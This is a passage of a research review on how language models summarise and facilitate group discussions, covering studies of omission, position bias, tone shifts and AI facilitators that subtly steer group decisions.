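Some groups ask a model what their goals should be. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 18 pairs of software professionals up to 90 minutes to design a bicycle parking app for a university campus, using a language model however they liked. The sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024 and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far behind current models, so the study is better evidence of how people behaved than of what language models can do.

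Three pairs asked the model to make a design decision. One pair was unsure how to structure the app's server side. The model described two options and their trade-offs, and encouraged the pair to choose. Another pair asked for the framework that was most widely supported, easiest to learn and able to work on any device. The model recommended React Native, and they adopted it.

The second pair had agreed on the criteria, and the model drew a conclusion from them. In the sports court example, that would mean announcing that the court should go ahead, based on the majority's views on demand and money. The React Native decision is less troubling because both designers could see the recommendation and reject it, whereas residents can't do this with a summary sent to a council after a meeting.

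Most of the pairs that used the model compared its answers with the requirements, corrected mistakes and often kept only part of an answer. But starting from the model's version limited how many alternatives they explored, and only three pairs looked for a different answer.

The study also shows that a model can easily miss part of a group's thinking. Each partner had a separate chat with the model. In one pair, both entered similar prompts, but their designs began to diverge, and they eventually let one person do all the typing. Jackson and colleagues call this "context drift". Only four pairs told the model about constraints or decisions they had settled outside the chat. Even a much better model couldn't take account of an agreement that two people reached aloud and never typed.

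### What researchers have measured

Beck and colleagues provide the most direct test of automatic extraction from real design groups. Their model identified each group's final solution and ten main considerations from the transcript. Two of the researchers did the same task for two of the five groups, and their results overlapped considerably with the model's but differed in emphasis. This is encouraging for a research tool, but in a design brief a difference in emphasis could matter a great deal because it may decide what gets built first. The researchers also compared the model's results with their own reading, and the participants might have disagreed with both.

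Simulations allow a stricter test, because researchers know what each simulated person wants. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a model plans a trip in a group chat with several simulated travellers and must summarise their preferences and conflicts at regular intervals. The travellers speak only when the model addresses them or when a plan violates a strong preference. The models recovered preferences incompletely, broke the group's constraints and served some travellers better than others, according to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with several people.

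*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested 26 models and found that even leading ones often failed to keep their priorities stable when users had conflicting aims. If the same happened in a design meeting, a requirement ranked first in one summary might rank lower in the next even though nobody had changed their mind.

Real people volunteer their opinions, which probably makes a typical design meeting easier than these simulations. The simulations are easier in another respect, because a simulated traveller's preferences are fixed, while residents often work out what they want as they talk. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) tested whether six models could identify each speaker's position in simulated decision conferences. Identifying positions is useful, but people can take the same position without having agreed to do anything together.

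None of these researchers asked the members of a real design group whether a model had correctly stated what they jointly intended. The two philosophical accounts suggest what to ask. After the model produces its statement, researchers could test Bratman's conditions by asking each person privately whether they intend the group to carry out the plan, and whether they believe the others do too. They could test Gilbert's by asking whether the others would have a right to complain if that person dropped the plan without consulting them. Some groups should also receive a statement with one plausible entry that nobody proposed. If people accept that entry as readily as the rest, their approval is weak evidence that the other entries are correct.

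## What AI summaries leave out, weaken or reword

Suppose a resident tells a planning meeting that she would hate to lose the old lime trees and could accept a sports court only if it were built well away from them. An AI summariser can misrepresent her in three ways without writing anything false. It can leave her out, give the court three paragraphs and the trees half a sentence, or write that "one participant raised the question of trees", which doesn't convey how strongly she objects to losing them.

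Researchers have measured all three faults, but mostly in summaries of parliamentary debates, online comments, product reviews and news interviews. None of the studies below measured how often the faults occur in summaries of real design meetings.

### Omission

An omission is hard to find because the summary contains no wrong sentence to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tested how well software can find omissions. They copied 80 summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts and removed one fact from each copy, such as a number, the reason for a decision, or a qualification like the "by day" left off the French whiteboard. The best existing check they tried, which tests whether the summary implies a given fact, scored 0.640. The score is the chance that the check rates a summary with an omission as more suspect than one without, so guessing would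 score 0.5. They also had the model Qwen2.5-14B judge eight times whether a summary had left something out, and its judgements scored only 0.552.

The researchers' own method changes a fact in the transcript, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable a language model then finds the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary includes the fact. With four small models (Falcon-7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B), the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also shifted the results, and a version that corrected for this scored only about 0.6. The user also has to specify which fact to look for, and knowing that is the main difficulty for a reader who wasn't at the meeting. The researchers planted the omissions themselves, so their test doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries leave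 facts out.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked at whom real summaries leave out. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They then gave another model, Qwen3 30B, only the summary and asked it to extract what each speaker had argued. They compared each extract with the original speech and scored the match from 0 to 1, giving 0 to any speaker missing from the summary.

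The score has two parts, which separate two kinds of unfairness. Recall is how much of the speech the summary covers. If recall is consistently lower for one group of speakers, the summaries have an inclusion bias. Precision is how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech. If precision is consistently lower for one group, the summaries have a hallucination bias, meaning they misrepresent what those speakers said rather than omit it.

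Three people checked a sample of the extracts and judged 96% of them accurate and complete. The comparison with the speech is less reliable. In a made-up debate about buying doughnuts, a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.56, while a summary that left out one of the three speakers scored 0.51. A single score therefore means little, but averages over many speeches are more informative.

Speaking order made a large difference. The regression in the study predicts these scores when a model summarises the whole debate in one step:

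| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

This is position bias, and only GPT-5 came close to avoiding it. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the two small models favoured late ones. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the people who spoke in the middle.

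The speeches stayed in their original order, so some of the pattern could be reasonable. The people who open or close a parliamentary debate are often its most important speakers, and a human summariser might give them more space too. But Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the beginning of the same debates in which Phi-4 favoured the end, so at least one of the two must have been responding to a speech's position rather than the speaker's importance.

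Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles also scored lower. The researchers used article counts as a rough guide to how much training data exists in each language. The effect of language was smaller than that of speaking order, and its cause is unclear. The models' poor handling of the original languages can't fully explain it, because it appeared even when they worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost detail, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The software that compared extracts with speeches may also work less well in less common languages, in which case part of the gap is measurement error.

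The Claude models covered more of what left-of-centre speakers said than of what others said. So did Phi-4, once a different method had reduced its position bias enough for the researchers to compare parties. The difference was mainly in recall, so the bias was in what the summaries included. The analysis allowed for when people spoke but not for how long or how clearly. Speeches that make concrete proposals may also be easier to summarise.

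### Unequal weight

A summary can mention every view and still give some too little room. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studied this with DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions. 300 Americans answered each of its ten questions. Five were yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping.

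GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers then recruited 4,500 more people, six for each summary. Each person wrote their own opinion on the question and rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary reflected it (representativeness). They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Finally, they compared it with a second summary.

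The raters had not contributed to the summaries they were rating. A low representativeness rating could therefore mean either that the summary had neglected a view or that no contributor had expressed it.

The researchers dealt with this by training a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on the ratings. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts how that person would rate the summary. They used it to score summaries by 18 models against each opinion the summaries were based on, so the results for those models are predicted ratings rather than ratings by people.

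The average over all four qualities ranged from 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini to 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. These scores compress the original ratings (rating = 8 × score − 1), so the two averages correspond to roughly 4.0 and 3.4 out of 5. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all within 0.01 of the top score. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

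To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways, first as people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and second as people whose opinions software identified as unusual in content compared with similar ones. They also applied the second definition to all ten original questions.

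| Who counts as a minority | Question | Gap in representativeness | Roughly, in points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said their view was unusual | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.6 |
| People who said their view was unusual | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Opinions that software found unusual | AI in people's lives | 0.04 | 0.3 |
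| Opinions that software found unusual | All ten | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| A random group, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gaps are small but consistent. Across the ten questions, the average gap for each of the 18 models was between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a better model made almost no difference.

Neither definition matches what a council officer would probably mean by a minority. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so it found people with unusual reasons, such as someone who thought tariffs were restarting conversations about race. If five residents out of 100 opposed any building in a park for ordinary reasons, and the other 95 disagreed, the five would not stand out. The people who described their own views as unusual were often just unsure, and many others had written much the same thing. The two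 groups shared less than 10% of their members.

A lower score for a rare view is also not always unfair. One participant used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a short summary for policymakers can reasonably leave that out. The researchers asked the models only for "an overall summary of the comments" and did not mention rare views. The study had no standard for how much space a rare view deserves and no summaries by careful people to compare with, so it cannot show how much of the gap is unfair.

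### How far to trust the judge

DeliberationJudge's scores for representativeness have a correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings, and so account for about a quarter of the variation. Averaged over the four qualities, its correlation was about 0.48, much higher than the roughly 0.20 of the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge's result may even be close to the best possible, but nobody knows how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary.

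Random errors by the judge would mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of opinions. Errors that differ for minority opinions would be a more serious problem. If the judge is worse at recognising an unusual opinion after a summary has reworded it, its scores will show a gap where a human reader would see none. One could test for this by having people with unusual opinions rate summaries that include those opinions, then comparing their ratings with the judge's scores.

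The judge also works poorly on new subjects. Its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two questions outside its training data, about phones in schools and flexible working. This doesn't undermine the results for minorities, because the questions on tariffs and AI were both in its training data. But a council could not use the judge to check a summary about a park without first collecting ratings from residents.

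### Why order mattered in one study and not the other

The introduction to the DeliberationBank study lists order bias among its findings, but the study's own test found none. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and measured how well the summaries represented comments from each part of the list. The scores went up and down without a clear pattern.

This is compatible with the results from the European Parliament, because the two studies measured different things. The parliamentary study counted an argument as covered only if the summary attributed it to the person who made it, whereas DeliberationBank counted a person's view as covered if the summary reflected it, whoever it came from. A model summarising 1,000 comments on tariffs could ignore the middle 300 and still cover nearly everything in them, since other people had made the same points at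 the beginning and end.

Design meetings are somewhere in between. Minutes often leave out names, and popular ideas come up several times, so a model could overlook one mention of more seating without much harm. The resident's remark about the lime trees is at more risk of being lost, because she may be the only person to mention them, and only once, an hour into a two-hour meeting. Neither study tested that case directly. A researcher could do so by moving one remark to different places in the same transcript and checking whether it still reaches the summary.

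### Changed tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured whether summaries change the tone of the original text. They used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed.

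| Model | Changed tone, reviews | Changed tone, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average is 21.86% of summaries. The models are small or old and well behind those that organisations now use, so the figure is a poor guide to current summaries.

Most changes in sentiment were between neutral and either positive or negative. GPT-3.5-turbo turned a positive text into a negative summary, or the reverse, in only 0.2% of interviews and 1.6% of reviews. In reviews, most changes were from positive or negative to neutral (about 70% for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 80% for Phi-3-mini). In interviews, sentiment changed both to and from neutral, and many neutral conversations were summarised as negative.

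A changed label doesn't always mean a distorted summary. In one example, a customer liked a tablet's apps and appearance but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary left out that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time, but it kept the main complaints, the praise for the apps and the decision to return it. Two careful people might have written summaries that received different labels. Without knowing how often that happens, it is hard to tell how many of the label changes were due to errors by the models.

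Positive and negative are also crude categories for a design meeting, where how sure someone is often matters more. "Maybe we could look at a ramp" and "we need a ramp" could get the same label. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this. It takes 199 moments from recorded meetings in which teams designed a remote control, and compares what the human project manager said next with what Llama 3.1 8B generated from the preceding few turns. The managers used 116 hedging words, or about 25 per thousand words, while the model used 94, or about 12 per thousand.

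The model was writing a facilitator's next remark rather than a summary, so this does not show that it removes hedges from what other people said. But if a model that writes minutes has the same tendency, a tentative idea could easily become a firm request. Sandro and Alfie nearly made this change to Jean's idea, and Jean's "would hope to do" had already become an "action".

### What instructions and pipelines can fix

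The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, but this does little. Cunningham and colleagues found that an instruction to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on position bias in any of the five models. With GPT-5, it made the summaries worse for all speakers, and the predicted score for a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the text's sentiment. Changes of tone fell from 21.9% to 21.0% in interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% in reviews.

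Dividing the work into stages reduced position bias more. In Cunningham and colleagues' most elaborate version, the model first summarised each speech under headings for its issues, positions, arguments and proposals. It then merged the entries under each heading across all the speeches and wrote the final summary from the merged lists. This reduced position bias in all five models. With Claude Sonnet 4, the predicted score for a speaker in the middle rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38, so the summaries became more equal partly because they covered the favoured speakers less well.

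The merging stage was essential to reducing position bias. When the models summarised each speech separately but skipped merging, the bias hardly changed in the Claude models and got worse in the small ones. Phi-4's predicted score for the last speaker rose to 0.55, while the score for a speaker in the middle stayed at 0.08. The gaps between languages and between parties remained with or without the merging stage.

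In a design meeting, this method might lose the most important part, which is what people agreed on. A parliamentary speech mostly makes sense alone, but the French residents' agreement on a daytime route consisted of a proposal, an objection, a new wording and several people saying yes. A summary of each resident's remarks would include many yeses without showing what they were answering. Meeting software would probably have to group the talk by proposal, keeping each one with its responses.

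Fixing one fault can also make another worse. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, some of them for invented facts, and none solved every problem. One remedy summarises the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, at equal length, and joins the results. When Llama 3 8B summarised reviews this way, the summaries were more similar to the source overall, but the share that were clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Discouraging the model from using negative words reduced changes of tone by less than one percentage point and raised the share closer to the beginning to 18.4%.

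### Counting before summarising

People make fewer mistakes with statistics when they think in counts, such as "how many out of 100?", than when they think in probabilities. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, tried the same idea on language models. In their frequency-framed prompt, they tell the model to first work out how many texts are, for example, positive and negative, and then write a summary that reflects those numbers.

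They tested it on groups of eight product reviews and groups of 30 political tweets. Each group was either evenly divided between two sides or split 75 to 25. One of their measures compares the balance of opinion in the summary's sentences with the balance in the source, and lower scores are fairer. The table shows this measure for models that were already told to think step by step, before and after adding the instruction to count. (The key to the published results labels increases as improvements, but the text treats lower scores as better.)

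| Model | Reviews | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.8 → 30.7 | 36.2 → 36.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2 → 25.9 | 32.6 → 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 → 28.0 | 35.0 → 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 → 30.0 | 37.2 → 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 → 28.0 | 38.4 → 33.0 |

Counting helped in six of the ten cases, but only four of those improvements were more than one point. Two of the study's other measures improved more consistently, but by small amounts. Llama 3.1 8B, which did worse with the new prompt, sometimes skipped the counting and went straight to the summary. The researchers think the method works better with larger models that can follow complicated instructions, though GPT-4o hardly benefited.

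The summaries were fairest when the researchers gave the models the correct counts. Organisers of a design meeting can supply these counts much more easily than someone summarising thousands of tweets. A facilitator can ask for a show of hands on each proposal and enter the numbers, so the model doesn't have to estimate from the transcript how many people agreed. A show of hands would also record the support of residents who say little, which a transcript can't show.

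Counts do not help with a point that only one person makes. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* proposes having the software build the summary from separate facts instead. In a 2025 example with GPT-4o, the resulting summary attributes suggestions to "Professor D" and "PhD F". Attribution makes omissions easier to notice, because speakers can look for their own names. In a public meeting, though, some residents may not want their names next to their opinions.

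### Would a person do better?

None of these studies gave human minute-takers the same material and measured whom they left out, how much weight they gave each view, or how they changed its tone. The percentages above are therefore error rates for particular models, and they cannot show whether a person would write fairer minutes for a council.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites earlier research in which people preferred language models' summaries to human-written ones, and the models' summaries contained fewer invented facts. But readers can prefer a summary without knowing what it leaves out. A fluent paragraph about the sports court would probably please anyone who hadn't heard about the lime trees. The closest comparison on design work is by Beck and colleagues, who found that a model and human researchers picked out similar considerations but emphasised them differently. Beck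 and colleagues did not test whose ideas the model and the researchers had each neglected.

People have weaknesses as summarisers. They get tired, they know some of the participants, and the leaders in São Tomé differed a great deal in what they recorded as consensus. Someone who was in the room also has advantages, such as having seen who looked unhappy when the group said yes. A blind test could compare human minute-takers with several current models by having participants judge whether each summary kept the strength of their main point. AI summarisers also need new measurements because the newest ones in the studies of omission and weight date from 2025, and there are much better models now.

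### Speaking to the note-taker

All of this assumes that people talk the same way whether or not an AI system is taking notes. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, predict that some people will tailor what they say to the AI summariser as well as to their colleagues, by repeating their points, using phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", and choosing when to speak. Many tools have a heading for action items, so a remark that uses that phrase is more likely to be listed there.

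This is plausible, but Evron and Schneier offer no recordings of people doing it in meetings. It would also be hard to do well without knowing which model would write the summary. For example, speaking early would have helped a member of the European Parliament with Claude Sonnet 4, but speaking last would have been better with Phi-4.

The evidence so far is one person's account of people paying less attention to meetings. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of AI in workplaces, a project lead at a software company reports that people are sometimes less involved because they know they can rely on the AI notes. The same person complains that the notes leave out who took on a task and turn passing remarks into new tasks, errors that people who weren't paying attention cannot correct.

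Users of AnchorNote, an augmented-reality tool that turns speech into notes during group work, liked not having to write, but they often had to check whether the tool had heard them correctly. To correct a note, they had to delete it and say the idea again. One participant in the 2026 study described being "focused on the system rather than the prompt". Another worried that the AI would miss nuances, because people who write their own notes know what to emphasise.

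If Evron and Schneier are right, people who use these tools at work will have an advantage, and a resident at her first planning meeting is unlikely to be one of them. Researchers could test this by telling half the groups in a study that an AI system will write the minutes and the other half that a person will, then comparing how often people repeat themselves or announce their own conclusions. Meanwhile, organisers can end each topic by asking everyone to state their main point in a sentence. This gives the resident with the lime trees the same chance as everyone else to put her point in a form that the summariser is likely to keep.

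## Whether AI facilitators change what groups decide

Most of the summaries discussed so far came after people had finished talking. An AI facilitator is a language model that takes part while people are still talking, so it could change what the group decides as well as the record of the discussion.

### Dividing real money among charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 participants to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. They worked online in groups of three, and each group completed three rounds, each with three different charities. In every round, participants divided a budget privately, discussed it in a text chat for up to five minutes, and then each divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more weight in the final donation, so people had a reason to compromise.

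Study 1 compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini in 68 groups. Each model had the same short instruction to help the group towards an exact split. Study 2 used only Gemini, in 225 groups. Each group had one round with a summarising facilitator, one with a questioning facilitator and one with no facilitator, in random order. The summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out tensions, and was instructed not to suggest amounts. The questioning facilitator had a list of six problems to look for, such as one person staying quiet. It most often detected people agreeing too quickly or without giving reasons.

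The researchers measured consensus with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (disagreement about the same charity) / (difference between any two allocations)

Both quantities are averages of squared differences. The second covers every pair of allocations in the group, including pairs for different charities. The researchers then rescaled α to (300α + 100) / 4, with a minimum of 0, so that complete agreement scores 100.

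If Ana and Ben both choose 60/20/20 and Chloé chooses 50/25/25, their score is 96. If Ana and Ben choose 40/30/30 and Chloé chooses 30/35/35, their score is 33, even though they are exactly as far apart in percentage points. The score measures disagreement relative to how unequal the allocations are, so a facilitator who drew people towards an even split could lower it without making them disagree more.

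The main results of Study 2 were:

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Average gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
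| Inequality in who spoke (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator produced a statistically significant gain in consensus. Consensus could not have risen much, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

Participants still preferred an AI facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participation was no more equal than before. The evidence for the illusion is mixed. In the abstract, they call inclusivity the main reason for the preference, but people who liked the summarising facilitator mentioned its recaps more often than inclusivity (141 comments against 90), and people who liked the questioning one mentioned its questions more often (134 against 106). Participants'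 ratings straight after each round do not show that they felt more heard. Counting messages is also a narrow test of inclusion, since a facilitator could give a quiet person's idea more influence by restating it, even if that person wrote nothing else.

### Restated numbers as anchors

The drop in money for the Global Fund for Women is the main evidence of steering, since nobody had told the model to favour or disfavour any charity. (The charity still received $838 in the end, slightly more than an equal share of the $7,200.)

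Parisi and colleagues suggest that the cause is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a number they have just seen. The facilitators often repeated the splits that participants proposed, including unusual ones. Once a facilitator repeats a number, it is harder to ignore and may seem more legitimate than when one person first suggested it. Repeating a resident's idea to the whole room had a similar effect in the French park meetings.

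One discussion from Study 1 shows how this could happen. Three participants, Bear, Badger and Alligator, were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. Bear had chosen 40/40/20. Alligator had given half to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but could "definitely change". The facilitator repeated both splits. Bear then offered to go up to 50/50. The facilitator put 50/50/0 to the group and kept repeating it until everyone had agreed, less than three minutes after the discussion began.

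The group might have reached 50/50/0 anyway. Bear changed position nine seconds after the facilitator first repeated Alligator's split, and could have been responding to Alligator rather than to the facilitator. The facilitator also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans.

The statistical evidence has weaknesses too. The researchers did not plan the steering analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Study 2 also allowed 18 comparisons, one for each of nine charities with each of two facilitators. If the facilitators had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05. The chance of at least one with p below 0.001 would be only about 2%, so the number of comparisons alone is unlikely to explain the result for the Global Fund for Women, which had p below 0.001.

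A more serious concern is that three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent observations. If the analysis counted them separately, a p-value of 0.001 could really be as high as about 0.06. The analysis also compared final allocations, not changes from people's first allocations. Different groups discussed the charity under each condition, so some of the gap may have existed before anyone spoke.

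Even if the shift is real, anchoring does not explain it very well. The larger drop came with the questioning facilitator, which was not assigned to restate people's proposals. Anchoring on unusual proposals should also move some groups up and others down. It would lower the average only if unusually low proposals for the charity were more common, or more persuasive, than unusually high ones.

Parisi and colleagues also found larger shifts for charities on which people without a facilitator varied more, and suggest anchoring as a reason. But averages for those charities are less precise, so larger gaps would also appear by chance. Groups with the Gemini facilitator in Study 1 gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator, but the groups without a facilitator were not part of Study 1, so this is not a comparison within one randomised experiment.

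Researchers could test anchoring directly by having the facilitator restate one member's proposal, chosen at random, and measuring whether the group moved towards it. In some groups, a person should do the restating. Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitator, so nobody knows whether a person who read out the same numbers would have had the same effect. They considered the cost prohibitive, and people rarely hire facilitators for five-minute meetings.

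### A facilitator that supplies the options

In another discussion from Study 1, the steering was easier to see. GPT-5 mini asked three participants for exact splits between a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid for Sudan, and listed three possible splits of its own. One participant, Llama, replied "option b". The model had set part of the agenda and had written the first position Llama stated.

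The model then kept averaging the group's numbers and asking people to accept the result. A participant called Swan wanted 20% for the rainforest and 40% for each of the others, but wrote "go 40-40-20", followed by "20 for rainforest". The model's next average counted Swan as wanting 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. It announced a combined proposal of 21/34/45, but Swan's intended split would have made it 14/34/52. The chat closed four seconds later, before anyone could object.

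The participants still entered their own final allocations, so the mistake did not have to affect the donation. If the model's average had been the official record, Sudan would have lost seven points because of the misreading. A stronger model would be less likely to make this mistake, but organisers can prevent it by asking people to enter each number next to the charity's name.

### Facts that only some members know

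The charity experiment can't show whether groups decided better or worse with an AI facilitator, because there is no correct way to divide the money. Researchers who want a task with a correct answer often use a hidden-profile task, in which each member receives only some of the facts and the best option becomes clear only when the group combines them.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave a task of this kind to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each city had ten facts about it, worth +1 if good and −1 if bad. Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but the facts each person received made Myloria look best.

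Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single reminder to share information, and some had a sixth participant as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted a message every 90 seconds. The core instructions for both the human and AI facilitators were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | AI |
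|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts shared (out of 30), compared with no facilitator | | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member shared a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups that would have chosen it by counting the facts they shared | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

The AI facilitator drew out more facts than any of the alternatives. One likely reason is that it pressed individuals to respond. On average, 68% of its messages addressed someone by name, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages, and almost a quarter of the human facilitators never addressed anyone by name. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with a page of instructions, so a trained facilitator would probably have done better.

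But the extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the differences in the share of groups that chose Eldoron could easily be due to chance. Groups gave too much weight to facts about Myloria, the city they had all preferred at the start. Alsobay and colleagues also suggest that sharing more facts may have left less time to discuss them.

A newer experiment found a clear improvement in group decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three were asked to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 checked the chat for new messages and scored how useful it would be to summarise, encourage a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It stepped in only when a score was above 70 out of 100. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others it wrote to each member privately. With either version, 56.5% of groups chose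 the right candidate unanimously, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator.

Better timing and a newer model may explain why this facilitator succeeded where GPT-4o had failed, but the task was also easier. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one of the three presumably started with the right answer, whereas in the city task all five people started with the same wrong answer.

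The measure of success also combines being right with being unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. A facilitator that only made people more willing to agree would also have raised this measure. Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators, and they note that the results may not carry over to decisions without a correct answer. Most design decisions have no correct answer, though hidden facts matter in them too. For example, one resident may be the only person who knows that a corner of the park floods every winter.

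*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites the charity and city experiments as evidence of a recurring pattern in which people like AI facilitation even though it rarely improves consensus and quietly steers outcomes. The claim about steering depends on the charity experiment, since the city experiment found no detectable effect on decisions.

### Asking questions before the meeting

An AI system can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had some participants talk to a chatbot for seven minutes before discussing a policy such as police use of live facial recognition. The chatbot, which was instructed to stay neutral, asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Other participants answered similar questions in writing without AI,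 or watched an unrelated video.

Across 391 groups of three, discussions held after people used the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality than discussions in either of the other conditions. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. The questions and the quality scores came from the same model, although Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and human readers.

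This approach avoids the risks of restating people's proposals to the group, but it can still influence opinions. People who used the chatbot tended to change their minds while reflecting, whereas the others changed theirs during the discussion. If a chatbot's questions nudged everyone in the same direction, the change would happen in private, where other members could not challenge it. The experiment measured discussion quality and individual opinions, but groups were not asked to make a joint decision.

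### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine has more control over a group's result than any of these facilitators, because it writes the statement that the group votes on. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. They describe it in Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it works like this:

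1. About five people each write a private opinion, typically around 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
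5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the opinions and critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those.
7. The participants choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

The second model learned to predict rankings from earlier participants' choices. It gives each candidate statement a score r for each person, and the probability that the person prefers statement A to statement B is

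P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the model expects the person to prefer it 73% of the time.

The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method. If one statement beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the method always picks it. The method also stops similar statements from splitting the vote. For example, three statements proposing gardens in slightly different words would not lose to one proposing a sports court just because the gardens' supporters were divided among the three.

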